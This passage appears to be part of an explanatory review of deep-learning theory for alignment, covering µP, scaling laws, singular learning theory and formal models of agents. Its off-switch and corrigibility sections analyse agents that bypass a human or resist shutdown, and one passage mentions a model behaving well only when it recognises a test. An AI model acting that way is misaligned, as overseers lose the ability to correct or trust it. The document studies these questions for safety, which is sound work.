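Several groups found that dividing the output by n instead of √n fixed this. Each weight must then move by about half its size to change the output by 1, at any width. In this limit, called the rich regime, the features adapt to the data. In an experiment that Simon and colleagues reproduce from Chizat and colleagues, a network of 200 neurons learned to copy a network of three. When the experimenters multiplied its output by 0.1, the neurons grew and lined up with the three they were copying. With a multiplier of 30, the loss also fell, but the weights barely moved. The lazy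 regime therefore depends on scale and can occur in a network of modest size.

The lazy theory still has some use, since there is some evidence that language models stay close to the lazy regime during fine-tuning, the further training that follows pretraining. A broader belief, which Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis, is that practical networks are rough approximations to infinite ones, as a weather model's grid approximates a continuous atmosphere. Nobody has yet made this precise, but Simon and colleagues say it would be refuted by a general benefit of finite size that developers could not get in any other way.

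### Tuning a small network to train a large one

The corrected limit led to the clearest practical success of this kind of theory, a scaling that lets developers tune hyperparameters (settings chosen before training) such as the learning rate and the scale of the starting weights on a small model and reuse them on a large one. In one test of plain layered networks with the standard scaling, the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten as the width went from 256 to 8,192.

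*Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) explains why. After one ordinary step of gradient descent, the output of a simple two-layer network of width n contains a sum of n squared weights, so it grows in proportion to n. Lowering the learning rate for the whole network would prevent this, but other layers would then barely learn. The paper's remedy, Maximal Update Parametrization (µP), scales each layer separately. For plain gradient descent, when the network becomes 32 times wider, the input layer's learning rate is multiplied by 32, the output layer's is divided by 32, and the hidden layers' stay the same. The output layer also starts with smaller weights. Every layer then changes by a similar amount at any width.

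To test the method, Yang and colleagues tuned the training settings on a model with 13 million parameters and used them to train BERT-large, a language model with 350 million. The search took about as much compute as one full training run, and the large model beat a well-tuned baseline, with a test loss of 1.683 against 1.731. Copying the settings without µP made training diverge. They then tuned settings on a model with 40 million parameters for a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion, using 7 per cent of the compute needed to train the large model. The large model's loss on held-out text was 1.98, against 2.03 for a version trained with the original settings.

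The GPT-3 comparison is confounded because the two models mistakenly used different forms of attention and the new one ran at higher numerical precision. A smaller translation experiment gives better evidence. With the same computing budget, a developer could try five settings on the full model or 64 on one a quarter as wide. Over 25 repetitions, the median translation score was 35.33 for settings transferred from the narrower model and 35.00 for settings tuned directly on the full one.

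Later work extended the method. *Don't be lazy* (2025) tested transfer between networks of 2 and 128 layers, and *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) used µP with Muon, a newer alternative to the usual update rules. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) transferred separate settings for each part of a model up to a run with 7.2 billion parameters and 143 billion tokens. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) used µP only as a tool, because searching at full scale would have taken too much compute.

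Sometimes the only gain is convenience. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), a version of µP for depth kept the best learning rate between 0.014 and 0.016 as models grew from 8 to 24 layers. Without it, the best rate fell from 0.016 to 0.008, but models tuned at each size performed about equally well with or without it.

The theory justifies transferring training settings across width, but the 2022 evidence for transfer across depth, batch size and training time was experimental. Settings that prevent overfitting do not transfer, because they also depend on the amount of data. According to *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026), the best peak learning rate still falls as training gets longer, so developers need a separate cube-root rule. Under that rule, a run eight times as long would use half the rate.

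Yang and colleagues also point out a puzzle. Transfer is useful only if the best learning rate settles at a small width while the model's performance keeps improving with size, since otherwise there would be no reason to train the large model. A theorem about infinite width does not explain why the two should settle at such different speeds. Simon and colleagues cite recent work suggesting that a few statistics of the network settle quickly and largely determine the best settings, but they describe this as a step towards an explanation.

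### Regularities that lack a full derivation

Deep learning has regularities that researchers found before they could explain them, just as Kepler found the shapes of the planets' orbits decades before Newton explained them. The best known are scaling laws, in which a model's loss on new text falls as a power of the amount of data, the number of parameters and the amount of computation. Developers use these laws to plan large training runs, but nobody knows in general why the curves are power laws or what determines their exponents.

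Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, offer a derivation for the case where data is the limit:

1. Words further apart in a text are less strongly related. Suppose the correlation between tokens n places apart shrinks like n^(−β).
2. A training set of P tokens measures any correlation with random noise of about P^(−1/2). The model can learn to use only correlations larger than the noise, so the useful context extends back about P^(1/(2β)) tokens.
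3. Knowing more of the preceding text makes the next token easier to predict. Suppose the remaining avoidable uncertainty shrinks like n^(−γ).
4. Put the length from step 2 into step 3. The avoidable loss then falls like P^(−γ/(2β)).

The measured value of γ for TinyStories, a collection of simple generated stories, is 0.325. If β were 1, a value chosen here for illustration, the exponent would be about 0.16. Ten times as much data would then cut the avoidable loss by about 31 per cent, and halving that loss would take about 71 times as much data.

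Once both numbers are measured, the formula has no constants left to adjust. Its predicted slopes matched those of small language models trained on TinyStories and on Wikipedia articles, especially models with longer contexts. But estimating γ required a trained model, so the value of γ doesn't depend on the text alone. The argument also assumes that the model quickly learns whatever is within its useful context, an assumption that Cagnetta and colleagues expect to fail for shallow networks. Nobody has yet tested the formula on a frontier model.

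Other laws are pure curve fitting. *Beyond the Black Box* describes a formula by Ye and colleagues for how loss depends on the mixture of training text, such as the shares of code and books. Developers fit its constants on small runs and use them to choose a mixture for a large one, without needing an explanation of why the formula works.

Another regularity concerns sharpness, the curvature of the loss in its most curved direction. On a simple bowl-shaped loss with curvature c, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the bottom by 1 − ηc, so the weight settles only if c is below 2/η. With a learning rate of 0.1, that threshold is 20. A curvature of 19 gives a factor of −0.9, so the weight overshoots by less each time, while a curvature of 21 gives −1.1, and the overshoots grow. When developers compute each step from the whole training set, the sharpness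 of a typical network rises during training until it reaches about 2/η, then hovers there. Researchers call this the edge of stability.

Theorists can explain why sharpness hovers. Damian and colleagues showed that as swings in the weights grow, they push the weights towards flatter regions, which damps the swings. In 2025, Cohen and colleagues closely predicted the path of the weights by treating training as a smooth flow with a penalty on sharpness. No one has yet explained quantitatively why sharpness rises in the first place in realistic networks.

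It is also unclear how sharpness relates to how well a network generalises. In the two-weight network with s = 4, the sharpness at a solution is a² + b². The weights 2 and 2 give a sharpness of 8, and the weights 8 and 0.5 give 64.25, but both networks compute the same function. With η = 0.1, gradient descent can settle at the first solution but not at the second. The learning rate therefore influences which weights training finds, but here that makes no difference to the network's behaviour. *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, by a researcher in the field, suggests that flatness may stand in for some deeper property of the solution.

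### The case for learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues argue that these results are the beginnings of one science, learning mechanics. Four of their five lines of evidence are solvable cases, limits, simple empirical laws and the theory of hyperparameters. The fifth is that very different networks often end up alike. For example, two image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures when started from the same random noise. If many systems share a behaviour, its explanation probably does not depend on the details of any one of them. This fifth line is less settled than the others, since how similar two networks look inside depends on the measure used.

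They set seven requirements for the finished theory. It should start from the training process, make quantitative statements and pass simple, repeatable experiments. It should cover training, internal features and final weights together, and be simple enough to give insight. It should also be useful to engineers and explicit about where it stops working. No theory yet meets all seven. The theory of µP does well on usefulness and prediction but gives a developer little information about what a network has learned. The theory of linear networks gives insight, but nobody would deploy such a network.

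Simon and colleagues also answer several objections. Some critics complain that decades of work have produced no theory, and the paper's reply is that large networks are recent and easy to experiment on, and that most sciences took decades too. Others object that language models are too complicated, but Simon and colleagues argue that partial theories such as µP already help without explaining the whole model. Some sceptics think the explanation lies in the data and not in the network, and Simon and colleagues accept that both need a theory. Others expect AI to develop the theory first, but Simon and colleagues argue that people who oversee AI systems will still want one they can understand.

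*Quick Paper Review*, written from the alignment side, argues that the field mostly explains what experimenters had already found, that µP is its one notable application, and that engineers could have reached µP by trial or from a simple toy model. The last point is plausible, as the two-layer calculation above is short. But the theory removed the need to guess which scaling to try, and several language-model teams have since built on µP.

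The first complaint is stronger, and predicting scaling exponents would be a good way to answer it. *Thoughts on learning mechanics* explains that a single exponent reflects the data, the architecture and the training method, so a theory that predicted it correctly would probably have the right concepts. The formula of Cagnetta and colleagues comes closest so far. A commenter on *Quick Paper Review* argues instead that sophisticated theory has had so little contact with frontier models because it lacks a theory of data. The reviewer replies that the failure of one kind of theory is no evidence that another will succeed.

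### What averages can offer alignment

Most quantities in these theories are averages, but many of the failures that worry alignment researchers are rare. In the driving example, the hazard added only 0.000007 to the average loss. A scaling law accurate to 0.001, which would be remarkably good, could still be off by more than a hundred times that amount. Strategic behaviour is even harder to detect from averages, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could have the same test loss as an honest one.

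Theories of training could still help determine which rule a network learns, as the linear network shows. Its solution assumes uncorrelated features, but in the coin game the coin was always at the right-hand end during training. Suppose two features are identical in training and each has its own pair of weights. The products of the two pairs then grow at the same relative rate until their sum reaches the target, so a product that starts twice as large as the other ends up twice as large. If instead both products start at 0.001, the target strength is 1, and the input encodes the end of the level with twice the magnitude of the coin, the feature for the end supplies about 98 per cent of the output. An agent like this would still run to the right-hand end if someone moved the coin.

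The result agrees with Levine's report that the encoding of the scene also determines which rule a linear policy learns. The calculation is much harder for a real agent because the network builds its own features, and nobody knows in advance how strongly it will represent a coin. A useful theory would have to predict that from the training data, and Simon and colleagues list a theory of natural data and a solvable model of nonlinear learning among their open problems.

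Proponents of learning mechanics compare it to physics, the study of a model's internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of its behaviour and goals to psychology. They do not claim that learning mechanics will explain a particular model's goals. They expect it to help safety mainly through the biology, mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the features and circuits inside a trained network. Interpretability researchers often assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, or that a circuit occupies a small part of the network. A theory of training might show when these assumptions hold. It might also explain why a mechanism forms, as theorists have begun to do for networks that learn modular arithmetic and for the attention heads that copy earlier text.

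*Quick Paper Review* objects that this leaves no hope of understanding the algorithms in any particular network, or of auditing it. That is a fair description of the theory alone, and the theory's help to interpretability is so far mostly a proposal. Interpretability researchers had also already found the mechanisms that theorists have explained, and nobody was trying to hide them. Singular learning theory, which describes training through degenerate solutions and Bayesian phases, also aims to link a network's development to its internal structure, and it gives a more specific account of the connection.

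## Singular learning theory

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe has spent more than two decades developing singular learning theory, which describes learning in models where many parameter settings compute the same function. Researchers at Timaeus apply it to neural networks to find out how training data determines what a network learns, so that developers can choose the data accordingly.

Classical statistics mostly assumes a regular model, in which every parameter setting gives different predictions and every small change to the parameters has a measurable effect. Neural networks meet neither condition. If a neuron's output weight is zero, its input weights can take any value without changing the network's output. A two-weight network with output abx computes 4x for every pair of weights whose product is 4. Statisticians call such models singular, and counting parameters, the usual way to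 measure a model's complexity, fails for them.

### The learning coefficient

The theory replaces the parameter count with the learning coefficient λ, which describes the loss near a solution. Suppose a model has one weight w and its loss is w². The weights with a loss below a small tolerance ε fill a range of length 2√ε, so halving ε divides that length by 2^(1/2). If the loss is w⁴, the range has length 2ε^(1/4), and halving ε divides it by only 2^(1/4). In general, the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly like ε^λ, so λ is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴. Each time ε is halved, specifying such weights takes about λ more bits.

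A regular model with d parameters has λ = d/2 at every solution, but a singular model can have a much smaller λ. The two-weight network's loss changes only when the weights move off the curve ab = 4, so its λ is 1/2 instead of 1. Watanabe defined λ for a whole model, while *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines it around each minimum of the loss, which lets researchers compare the solutions that one network might reach.

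### Trading accuracy against complexity

A Bayesian learner gives each setting of the weights a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(−nL), where n is the number of examples and L is the average loss on them. To find how probable a whole region of weights is, we add up these values across it. For the loss w² with a flat starting distribution, the total is √(π/n). The free energy is minus the logarithm of the total, so here it is ½ ln n plus a constant, and for w⁴ it is ¼ ln n plus a constant. Watanabe proved that under certain technical conditions the same pattern holds for singular models in general. When n is large, the free energy of a region around a solution is approximately

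F ≈ nL + λ ln n.

The region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. Suppose solution A has a loss 0.01 lower than solution B, but its λ is higher by 5. A's greater accuracy lowers its free energy by 0.01n relative to B's, and its greater complexity raises it by 5 ln n. The two solutions are equally probable when n / ln n = 500, which happens at about 4,170 examples. With fewer examples, the simpler but less accurate B is more probable. The change is abrupt. The odds are about 330 to 1 in favour of B at 3,500 examples and about 1,700 to 1 in favour of A at 5,000. Researchers call this a Bayesian phase transition.

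The formula leaves out smaller terms, including the starting probabilities, which can matter at this scale. If the starting probability of B were about 22,000 times that of A, the switch would come at about 5,300 examples, and if the ratio were reversed, it would come at about 3,000.

### Measuring λ in a trained network

Mathematicians know λ exactly for only a few types of model. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) lists deep linear networks of any depth among them, while *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives only upper bounds for networks with a nonlinear layer. For other networks, researchers use the estimator of Lau and colleagues:

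1. Start from the trained weights w* and record their loss.
2. Move the weights by repeated small steps of gradient descent with random noise added, and with a pull back towards w*.
3. Average the loss over the weights visited.
4. Multiply the rise in loss by n / ln n.

If small random changes barely raise the loss, the estimate is low. The average rise is multiplied by n / ln n because the learner's formula multiplies the loss by 1 / ln n, which makes the learner less sensitive to the data than an ordinary Bayesian one. For the loss w², the average rise is then exactly ln n / (2n), so the estimate is 1/2, and for w⁴ it is 1/4. For a real network with 50,000 examples, an average rise of 0.1 gives an estimate of about 460.

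*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) found that estimates of λ agreed with the known values for deep linear networks of up to 100 million parameters. *From Global to Local* (2025) tested five sampling methods on models of up to about the same size, and one that adapts the step size for each weight did best. None of the five is guaranteed to converge. When the true λ is unknown, it is hard to tell whether the sampling has run long enough, and tuning it can take a lot of compute. The largest networks in use have about 10,000 times as many parameters as the largest networks in these checks.

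Estimates of λ do vary with training settings that affect generalisation. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with different settings. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (which carries part of each step into the next) gave lower estimates of λ and better test accuracy. The training loss fell to nearly zero in most runs, so it could not distinguish these networks as the λ estimates did.

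### Stages of training

If gradient descent behaves like a Bayesian learner with a growing number of examples, training should move in jumps from simple, inaccurate solutions to complex, accurate ones. In 2023, Chen and colleagues found such jumps in the toy model of superposition, a tiny network that has to store more features than it has dimensions. Each drop in loss came with a rise in λ. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues then studied small transformers. According to Carroll, a co-author, their results show that the ability to learn from examples in the prompt emerges in separate stages, which researchers can find from the geometry of the loss without knowing in advance what the model is learning.

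Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied a case closer to the two-solution example. They trained transformers on regression problems, where a network could either learn a general method or memorise the training problems. Memorising gave the lower loss and the higher λ. Training approached the general method first and then moved on to memorisation, the order the free energy formula gives.

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extended the theory to reinforcement learning in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. They replace the loss with regret, the gap between the best achievable average reward and the average reward of the agent's policy. They prove a free energy formula of the same form, with n now counting episodes. Their main assumption is that no episode earns more than the best policy would earn on average from the same starting point. This holds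 if actions have predictable results and the network can represent the best policy, but it fails in a game of dice, where a lucky player can beat the best policy's average.

Their experiment resembles the coin game. An agent moves around an 11 by 11 grid to find a piece of cheese, which is in the top left corner in 40 per cent of episodes and at a random place in the rest. Training usually passed through three policies. At first the agent moved up or left at random. Next it headed for the top left corner, collecting the cheese if it was on the way, and then it learned to go straight to the cheese. Over 25 runs the average estimates of λ for the three phases were 28, 126 and 329, and λ rose sharply at each change. Elliott and colleagues had picked the settings at which the most runs showed both transitions. With other settings, some agents skipped the middle phase.

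The experiment confirms the order of the phases and the rise in λ, but the formula should also predict when the phases change. The second policy misses the cheese in about 42 per cent of episodes, which lowers average reward by roughly 0.37. If the estimates of λ are accurate, a Bayesian learner would abandon this policy after about 4,600 episodes. Comparing that figure with actual training would require knowing how many gradient steps correspond to one Bayesian example, and Elliott and colleagues describe the relationship between gradient training and Bayesian learning as an open problem.

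### What the theorems cover

The most common objection is that the theorems describe Bayesian learners, whereas developers use gradient descent. The two differ even in the two-weight network, where the solutions (2, 2) and (8, 0.5) have the same λ but gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 can settle only at the first. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, accept that the link between the two kinds of learning is a hypothesis, not a theorem. They and other researchers at Timaeus reply that the Bayesian theory's predictions have often held in ordinary training, as in the cheese experiment.

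Joar Skalse raises a different objection in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. He argues that the main thing to explain is why networks learn functions that generalise, and that λ cannot explain this because it depends on how a model is parameterised. For example, a model that outputs wx and one that outputs w³x both compute the zero function at w = 0, but if that function is correct, λ is 1/2 for the first model and 1/6 for the second. Skalse also gives a 15-parameter model of polynomials in which the function with the lower λ is not the one people would consider simpler. The theory applies to that model too, so it cannot by itself show that networks favour the functions people would expect.

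Daniel Murfet of Timaeus largely conceded this in the discussion of the post. He distinguished how a model with more parameters than examples can generalise at all from why neural networks do so on natural data. He thinks the theory comes close to answering the first question and reduces the second to why networks have a low λ on natural data, which he calls important and unsolved. Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, pointed out that a Bayesian learner's expected error on new examples is about λ/n. With 50,000 examples and λ = 500, that is 0.01, however many parameters the network has. Skalse replied that networks are puzzling because they generalise from limited data, whereas classical theory already covers the limit of infinite data. Murfet answered that only experiments can show how large n has to be for the formula to hold, and that it had worked surprisingly well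 at fairly small n in the toy models.

In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Vaintrob doubts that real networks reach the theorem's large-data limit. The theorem fixes the number of parameters and lets the data grow, but a real network has so many parameters that the formula might need exponentially large amounts of data. The formula also needs the flat directions to be exactly flat. Suppose the loss is w⁴ + 0.0001w². The second term dominates near zero, so the true λ is 1/2, but until there are around 100 million examples, the learner behaves as if λ were 1/4. An estimate from a realistic amount of data can therefore differ from the theorem's λ and still be useful.

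Vaintrob gives two cases where he thinks the theory fails even for Bayesian learning. The first is networks that learn modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces). Another theory accurately predicts their free energy from the typical behaviour of many neurons, and the coefficient it gives is not a ratio of whole numbers, as λ has to be. The second is approximating one large weight matrix by the product of two smaller ones. The strengths in real matrices fade gradually, with no clear gap between the large ones and those near zero, and the formula then gives the wrong growth rate. Deep linear networks with a known λ can't settle this, because their flat directions are exact by construction. Vaintrob still admires the experiments by Timaeus, which he thinks measure quantities from statistical physics that are meaningful whether or not singularities explain them.

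### Steering a network through its data

The sampling used to estimate λ can also show which training examples matter. If the sampled networks, which are slightly altered versions of the original, tend to do badly on a test question when they do badly on a training example, then more training on that example should improve the answer. Kreer and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to data attribution, which tries to trace a model's behaviour to the training examples responsible for it.

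Baker and colleagues (2025) apply singular learning theory to the parts of a network. They borrow the idea of susceptibility from physics, where it is the rate at which a material's magnetisation responds to a magnetic field. A network's susceptibility is the rate at which some internal quantity responds when the training data shifts slightly towards a particular token. The quantity could be how freely one attention head's weights can vary without raising the loss. Researchers can estimate the susceptibility by sampling weights near those of one trained network, without retraining it. Wang and Murfet report that when Gordon and colleagues grouped tokens by their susceptibilities in a small language model, half of the groups matched features that a standard interpretability method had found in a larger model of the same family.

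Patterning runs this calculation backwards, from a desired internal change to a change in the data. Suppose one unit of extra data of type P raises λ by 1 for solution A and by 3 for solution B, while one unit of type Q raises it by 3 for A and by 1 for B. A developer who wants to lower λ by 1 for A and raise it by 1 for B would add half a unit of P and remove half a unit of Q. If the two solutions have equal loss, this makes A more probable relative to B. When there are more types of data than targets, many different data changes can meet the targets, and patterning uses the smallest.

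Wang and Murfet's first experiment targeted the induction circuit of a language model with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads. This circuit is a group of heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. The researchers used susceptibilities to identify the tokens most closely tied to the circuit, then gave those tokens 0, 1, 2 or 4 times their normal weight in training, with four models for each setting. The circuit hardly formed at zero weight and formed sooner at higher weights. Models at the highest weight often had three induction heads, while the normal ones had one or two. But anyone who knew what the circuit does could have guessed that removing repeated text would weaken it.

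The second experiment is a better test because the network could learn either of two rules. Small transformers had to classify rows of brackets as correctly nested or not. The training data left out every row with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, such as ")(", so a network could score perfectly by checking the nesting or just by counting. Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in 30 trained networks, some of which checked the nesting while others counted. They then made two new training sets by adding rows that both rules reject, and trained 100 networks on each set.

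| Training data | Intended effect | Measured effect on λ | Average accuracy on the omitted rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | None | 0.310 |
| Extra rows that are almost nested | Raise λ for nesting | Rose for nesting, hardly changed for counting | 0.004 |
| Extra rows with almost equal counts | Raise λ for counting | Fell for both rules, most for nesting | 0.497 |

With the almost nested rows, all 100 networks learned to count. The other set moved networks towards the correct rule, but through a different mechanism than planned, and average accuracy reached only about half. Wang and Murfet suggest that the method's assumption of tiny changes to the data may not have held. The method also needed examples of networks that had already learned each rule. A developer who wants an honest model and fears a deceptive one may have examples of neither, or may be unable to tell them apart.

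Wang and Murfet write that larger models will require estimates of susceptibility that take less compute, and that the link between the quantities they control and safety needs more study. None of the experiments described here changed how a deployed model is trained.

### From data to behaviour

In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) base an argument about alignment on this theory. Most current alignment methods change the training data or the feedback. The data shapes the geometry of the loss, the geometry shapes the algorithms that the network learns, and those algorithms determine how it behaves on new inputs. Two networks can pass the same tests with different algorithms, so Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that developers need to understand the whole chain from data to behavior.

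The evidence is strongest that data influences geometry. The loss is an average over the data, so changing the data changes its shape, and the bracket experiment measured such changes in λ. Predicting these changes is harder, as the set with almost equal counts showed.

Researchers have proved the step from geometry to algorithms for Bayesian learners, but it remains a hypothesis for gradient descent. The 100 networks that all learned to count are good evidence for that hypothesis in a small case. However, λ is a single number, so it can rank solutions that researchers have already found without describing what those solutions do, and two quite different algorithms could have the same λ. Susceptibilities give more detail, though so far mostly in small models.

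The last step is nearly true by definition, since the algorithm a network runs determines its output on every input. Identifying the algorithm is harder. The bracket networks mostly followed one of two known rules, but Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect large networks to behave more like collections of partial programs and rules of thumb. Knowing some of these would not tell a developer which will control the model's behaviour in a new situation.

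Their most worrying conclusion is that perfect training data might not be enough. Suppose the data makes the intended behaviour the unique best solution, but a simpler behaviour does almost as well. By the free energy formula, a Bayesian learner would choose the simpler one until it had enough data. In the driving example, mishandling the rare hazard added about 0.000007 to the average loss. Over a trillion training examples this comes to about 7 million, while ln n is only 27.6. A model that mishandles the hazard would still be more probable if its λ were lower than the safe model's by more than about 250,000. Nobody knows whether the difference is that large in a network with trillions of weights, and the safe behaviour could even be the simpler one.

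Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider the objection that trial and error will be enough to align future models. They compare AI to steam engines, which people built by tinkering until higher pressures caused fatal accidents and made a theory of heat necessary. They also accept that the understanding needed for safety may be out of reach.

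## Mathematical models of agents

Theories of training describe how a network's weights change, but they have no terms for what a system wants or believes, or for when it will let people correct it. Alignment researchers often use these concepts, and some tried to define them exactly before anyone could prove much about real systems. An exact definition lets researchers work out when two reasonable aims conflict, and may let them check whether a trained network has the defined property.

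Levine gives two definitions of an agent. In both, the agent has a world model, which gives the probability of each observation in each hidden state of the world and the likely effects of each action. The agent also has a belief, a probability distribution over the hidden states that it updates with every observation. In economics, the agent's goal is a utility function that scores every possible course of events, and the agent tries to maximize the expected score. In theoretical neuroscience, the goal is a probability distribution over the observations the agent prefers, and the agent acts to make its observations unsurprising under that distribution. For example, an animal whose goal distribution centres on a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising and looks for shelter. The definitions largely agree because the logarithm of the goal distribution can serve as a utility function.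 However, the neuroscience agent also values information directly, whereas the economic agent seeks it only as a means to other ends.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the best-known use of such definitions, analyses when a robot would let a person turn it off. The robot aims to maximise the person's utility but is unsure what that is. It can act without consulting her, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and let her either allow it or switch the robot off.

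Suppose the robot thinks its action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +2 to the person and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −1. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 on average. If the robot waits, and the person always knows which case it is, she allows the good action and stops the bad one. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 on average, so the robot does better by leaving the switch alone.

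Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot does at least as well by letting a rational person decide whether to switch it off as by acting immediately or switching itself off. Deferring to her is strictly better if the robot thinks its action could turn out either good or bad, because her decision gives it information it lacks. If she pressed the switch at random, her decision would give it no information, and deferring would never beat the better of the other two options.

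People make mistakes, however. If the person decides wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 1.2(1 − e) − 0.4e = 1.2 − 1.6e, which falls to 0.8 at e = 0.25. A robot that expects her to err more than 25 per cent of the time will bypass her. This limit falls as the robot becomes more confident that the action is good, to about 5 per cent at 90 per cent confidence and about 0.5 per cent at 99 per cent. The limit also depends on the type of error. With the original odds, the robot will bypass a nervous person who never allows a bad action but blocks more than a third of the good ones.

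A machine is sometimes right not to let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) gives the human a fixed chance of acting irrationally. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows any pattern of human mistakes and treats the off-switch game as a model of every decision to defer to a person.

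In the model, the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, so developers cannot solve the problem by making it as uncertain as possible. Extra uncertainty makes the robot more willing to wait but worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss grows with the number of actions available.

The model also treats the person's decision as the robot's only source of information. A robot that could disable the switch and check for itself whether the action was good before choosing would avoid human errors and get the full 1.2. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) considers a person who sees only part of the situation. Suppose only the robot can tell whether the action is good. The person would always allow it, because it is worth 0.8 on average, whereas a robot that relied on its own knowledge would get 1.2. According to the paper, a rational AI always defers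 to a better-informed human and never to a less-informed one, which is a problem for supervising systems that know more than their supervisors.

All these games assume that the robot's goal is to satisfy the person's preferences. They show when a robot that is uncertain about those preferences will stay open to correction, but they don't address how to give a system that goal.

### Corrigibility

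In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues studied the harder case of an agent with a fixed utility function that may be wrong. They called an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair safety measures that break, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes. Thorstad (2026) restates these four conditions in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*.

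Suppose an agent expects 10 units of utility if it carries on and 0 if its programmers shut it down. It will give up as much as 10 units to stop them from pressing the button. Giving it 10 units for shutting down when they press the button would make it indifferent. But if the wire to the button came loose and mending it would lose the agent 0.01 units, the agent would leave it loose, which breaks the third condition. With 11 units as compensation, the agent would try to get the button pressed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues summarise the 2015 result as showing that, at best, the agent can be indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. None of the constructions that Soares and colleagues considered met all four conditions.

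Elliott Thornley's 2024 theorem, as Thorstad describes it, covers agents whose preferences meet six conditions. Most are standard, such as transitivity. The contentious one is that the agent does not care what it did to the shutdown button, only what happened afterwards. Suppose the agent values carrying on at 10 and shutdown at 4. Someone will press the button with probability 0.5 if the agent leaves it alone, 0.1 if the agent tries to prevent this, and 0.9 if the agent tries to press it. The expected values of these options are 7, 9.4 and 4.6, so the agent tries to prevent the press. If it preferred shutdown, it would try to press the button. It leaves the button alone only if it has no preference between the two outcomes.

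Thorstad objects that the theorem leaves out the human request. A dog may want to eat something foul and still drop it when told to. An urgent request to shut down also gives the agent evidence that continuing would be harmful, as in the off-switch game, and an agent that respects human wishes would not be indifferent between obeying and resisting. This is a fair criticism of using the theorem to argue that dangerous systems will be hard to switch off. But it assumes that the agent cares enough about what people want, and people would most need to switch off an agent whose training had failed to produce that concern.

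Researchers have since looked for conditions under which deference does hold. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an agent uncertain of its objective will shut down appropriately if, among other things, the human never requests shutdown needlessly and the agent knows what the human has observed. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) specifies a small set of utilities that guarantee corrigibility in an adapted one-step version of the partially observable game. These utilities cover matters such as truthfulness, reversible actions and a working off switch. Another approach changes the training objective so that agents learn to have no preference between longer and shorter runs.

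### Agents inside the world they model

The models so far treat the agent as separate from its environment, as a player is separate from a video game. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) examines agents that are part of their environment, smaller than it and made of the same material. Such an agent cannot hold a complete model of the world, because the model would have to contain the agent. It may also have to reason about its own choices. Suppose a program can take $5 or $10 and decides by looking for proofs about what each choice would earn. If it takes the $5, the statement "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true in ordinary logic, because its first half is false. If the program found a proof of this statement, it would take the $5 because of that proof.

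The framework gives researchers a shared list of such failures, and they have turned some of them into questions with answers. Levine describes an example in which two programs read each other's source code before playing a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on a proof about the other's. Both will cooperate if a proof that they cooperate exists, and the logic they use can verify this, so by Löb's theorem such a proof does exist. A version with a limit on proof length also works if the limit is large enough, though how large is an open problem. There is still no accepted general account of how an embedded agent should choose.

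Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, addresses uncertainty about statements that an agent could in principle prove but has not yet had time to. The ordinary rules of probability can't represent this uncertainty, because they give every provable statement a probability of 1. A logical inductor instead gives each statement a price each day, as if it were a share that pays $1 if true. By definition, no trader who runs in polynomial time and risks a limited amount can make unlimited profit from these prices. Suppose the inductor kept charging 30 cents for statements of the form "this distant digit of π is a 7", while only one in ten turned out to be true. A trader who sold them all would gain about 20 cents on each on average, and the total profit would grow without limit, so the prices must eventually fall towards 10 cents.

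"Logical Induction" defined exactly what reasonable confidence in unproved mathematics would look like. It treats confidence as market prices and requires that no efficiently computable trader can make unlimited profit from them while risking a limited amount. A trader could still make a million dollars before the prices improved, and the definition sets no deadline for that improvement. The known algorithm is also far too slow for practical use, and no one has used this work to derive a test of a trained network's confidence.

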